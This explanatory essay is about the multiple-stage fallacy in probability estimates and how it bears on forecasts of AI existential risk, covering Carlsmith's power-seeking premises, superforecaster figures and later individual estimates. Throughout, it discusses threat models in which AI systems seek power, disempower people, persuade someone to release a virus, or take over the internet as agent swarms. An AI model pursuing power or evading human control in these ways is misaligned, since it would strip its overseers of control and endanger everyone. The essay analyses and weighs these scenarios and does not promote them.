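Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can give too low an estimate. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%, or about 87% per stage. Winning the early stages was evidence that Trump would win the later ones.

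*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* blames Silver's assumption that the stages were independent, like coin tosses. If each of the 17 major candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, even though one of them had to win. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low figure might still have been reasonable in August, when Trump hadn't passed any of the stages.

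### How splitting a claim can lower the answer

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast to warn against this style of estimate. Part of the problem is that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. If an outcome has a 50% chance and a forecaster divides it into ten steps, each step should get about 93%. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80% instead ends up with 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

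The same caution can make it look unlikely that people will stay in control. Suppose somebody lists ten things that must go right for that to happen and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives people an 11% chance of staying in control and an 89% chance of losing it, so this calculation and the earlier one can't both be right, even though both look careful.

The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith's framing, in which people only have to avoid a catastrophe, may bias readers towards low estimates of the risk. He would instead ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

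Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also preferred fewer steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. He gave an 85% chance that the relevant systems would arrive, 95% that they would be difficult to make safe, and 95% that catastrophe would follow if both were true, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from disagreement over how hard it is to make machines safe and how well people would respond, so rearranging the steps would not close it.

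Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect the result, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. He gives a better reply in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he says that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many things have to be true. Kaufman defends such models in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* because they make people think through the steps when they have little else to go on. He had used one to decide whether to pay to have his body frozen after death, and had set the probability that would persuade him before calculating the result.

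### Several routes to the same outcome

Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound, since people could lose power even if some of his premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for other ways machines might seek power. The higher figure still excludes cases in which no machine seeks power, such as much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and cases in which people use AI to seize power themselves.

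Suppose these routes have chances of 5% for machines that seek power, 10% for a gradual handover and 3% for a human seizure of power. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 17%.

Only the first figure comes from Carlsmith, and the others are for illustration. The routes probably aren't independent, because careless governments and companies would make all three more likely. The total would be 10% if the smaller risks occurred only in futures where the gradual handover also happened, and 18% if no two could happen together.

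Listing many routes to an outcome can inflate the estimate of its probability, just as listing many steps can shrink it. Twenty independent routes with a 3% chance each give about a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. If the correct figure for each were 1%, the chance would be about 18%.

### What forecasters say

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess Carlsmith's six premises. In May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest. They thought people would probably stop a machine's bid for power before it disempowered everybody.

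Their figures multiply to about 0.2%, but when they estimated the whole argument directly, their median answer was 1%. A group's median for the whole argument doesn't have to equal the product of its medians for each step, which could explain the gap, but dividing a claim into steps may also lower the answer. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070.

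Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat. The superforecasters' written reasons hadn't persuaded him much, and he pointed out that their track record was less proven on longer-term questions. He also thought the sixth premise was largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record is little help.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split in a 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The organisers wanted participants to persuade one another, but one participant later wrote that there was hardly any arguing, at least in their group. Both projects predate most of the evidence on AI agents.

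Recent estimates from individuals are higher, but their basis is less clear. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he considers the risk from present models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2070, the cumulative risk would be about 37%, far above Carlsmith's 2021 figure. But Hubinger may think most of the danger lies in the next ten years.

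Soares told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he considers human extinction the most likely outcome. Amodei, in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton says anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

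Averaging these numbers would make little sense because they cover different periods, and "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The estimates are also not independent, since Hubinger, Amodei and Carlsmith have all worked for the same company.

None of these questions is about whether robots will become the dominant species. If a machine persuaded somebody to release a virus that killed everyone, a forecast of extinction would be correct, but the machine might soon stop running because nobody would be left to maintain the power grid. Robots could also outnumber or control people without humans going extinct. Carlsmith's fifth premise is closest to the prediction because it concerns who has power, but the machines he describes don't need bodies. Soares does discuss robots, and warns that once they can build the factories and power plants needed to make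 more robots, they will be in a sense "a new mechanical life form", and that people must stop before then. He doesn't give a separate probability for that.

### Whether anyone could prove the forecasts wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that such claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she told CNN, they resemble religious arguments. Some people who fear AI partly agree. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises people who used quasi-religious language about AI in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

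Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before governments base laws on the threat. He says that someone with a design for a deadly virus would still have to carry out many delicate steps in the right order and under the right conditions. Instructions for making chemical weapons are already public, but laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare.

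Soares thinks such details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. That could be true, but he could give the same reply to any objection about methods. When Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, Soares can answer that the machine would make its own weapons. People expect a strong chess program to win with moves they can't foresee, because such programs have won thousands of games, but there is no similar record of superintelligences defeating humanity.

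Waiting for the deadline wouldn't settle much either, because extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade while the other gives 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the odds between them shift only from 50:50 to about 48:52.

Claims about the steps along the way are easier to test. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right, and people could measure whether power-seeking machines had caused a trillion dollars of damage. In September 2026, Amodei set a much shorter deadline. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News'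 *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their work to do that. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei and his critics could still disagree about whether the safeguards prevented it or the danger was never real.
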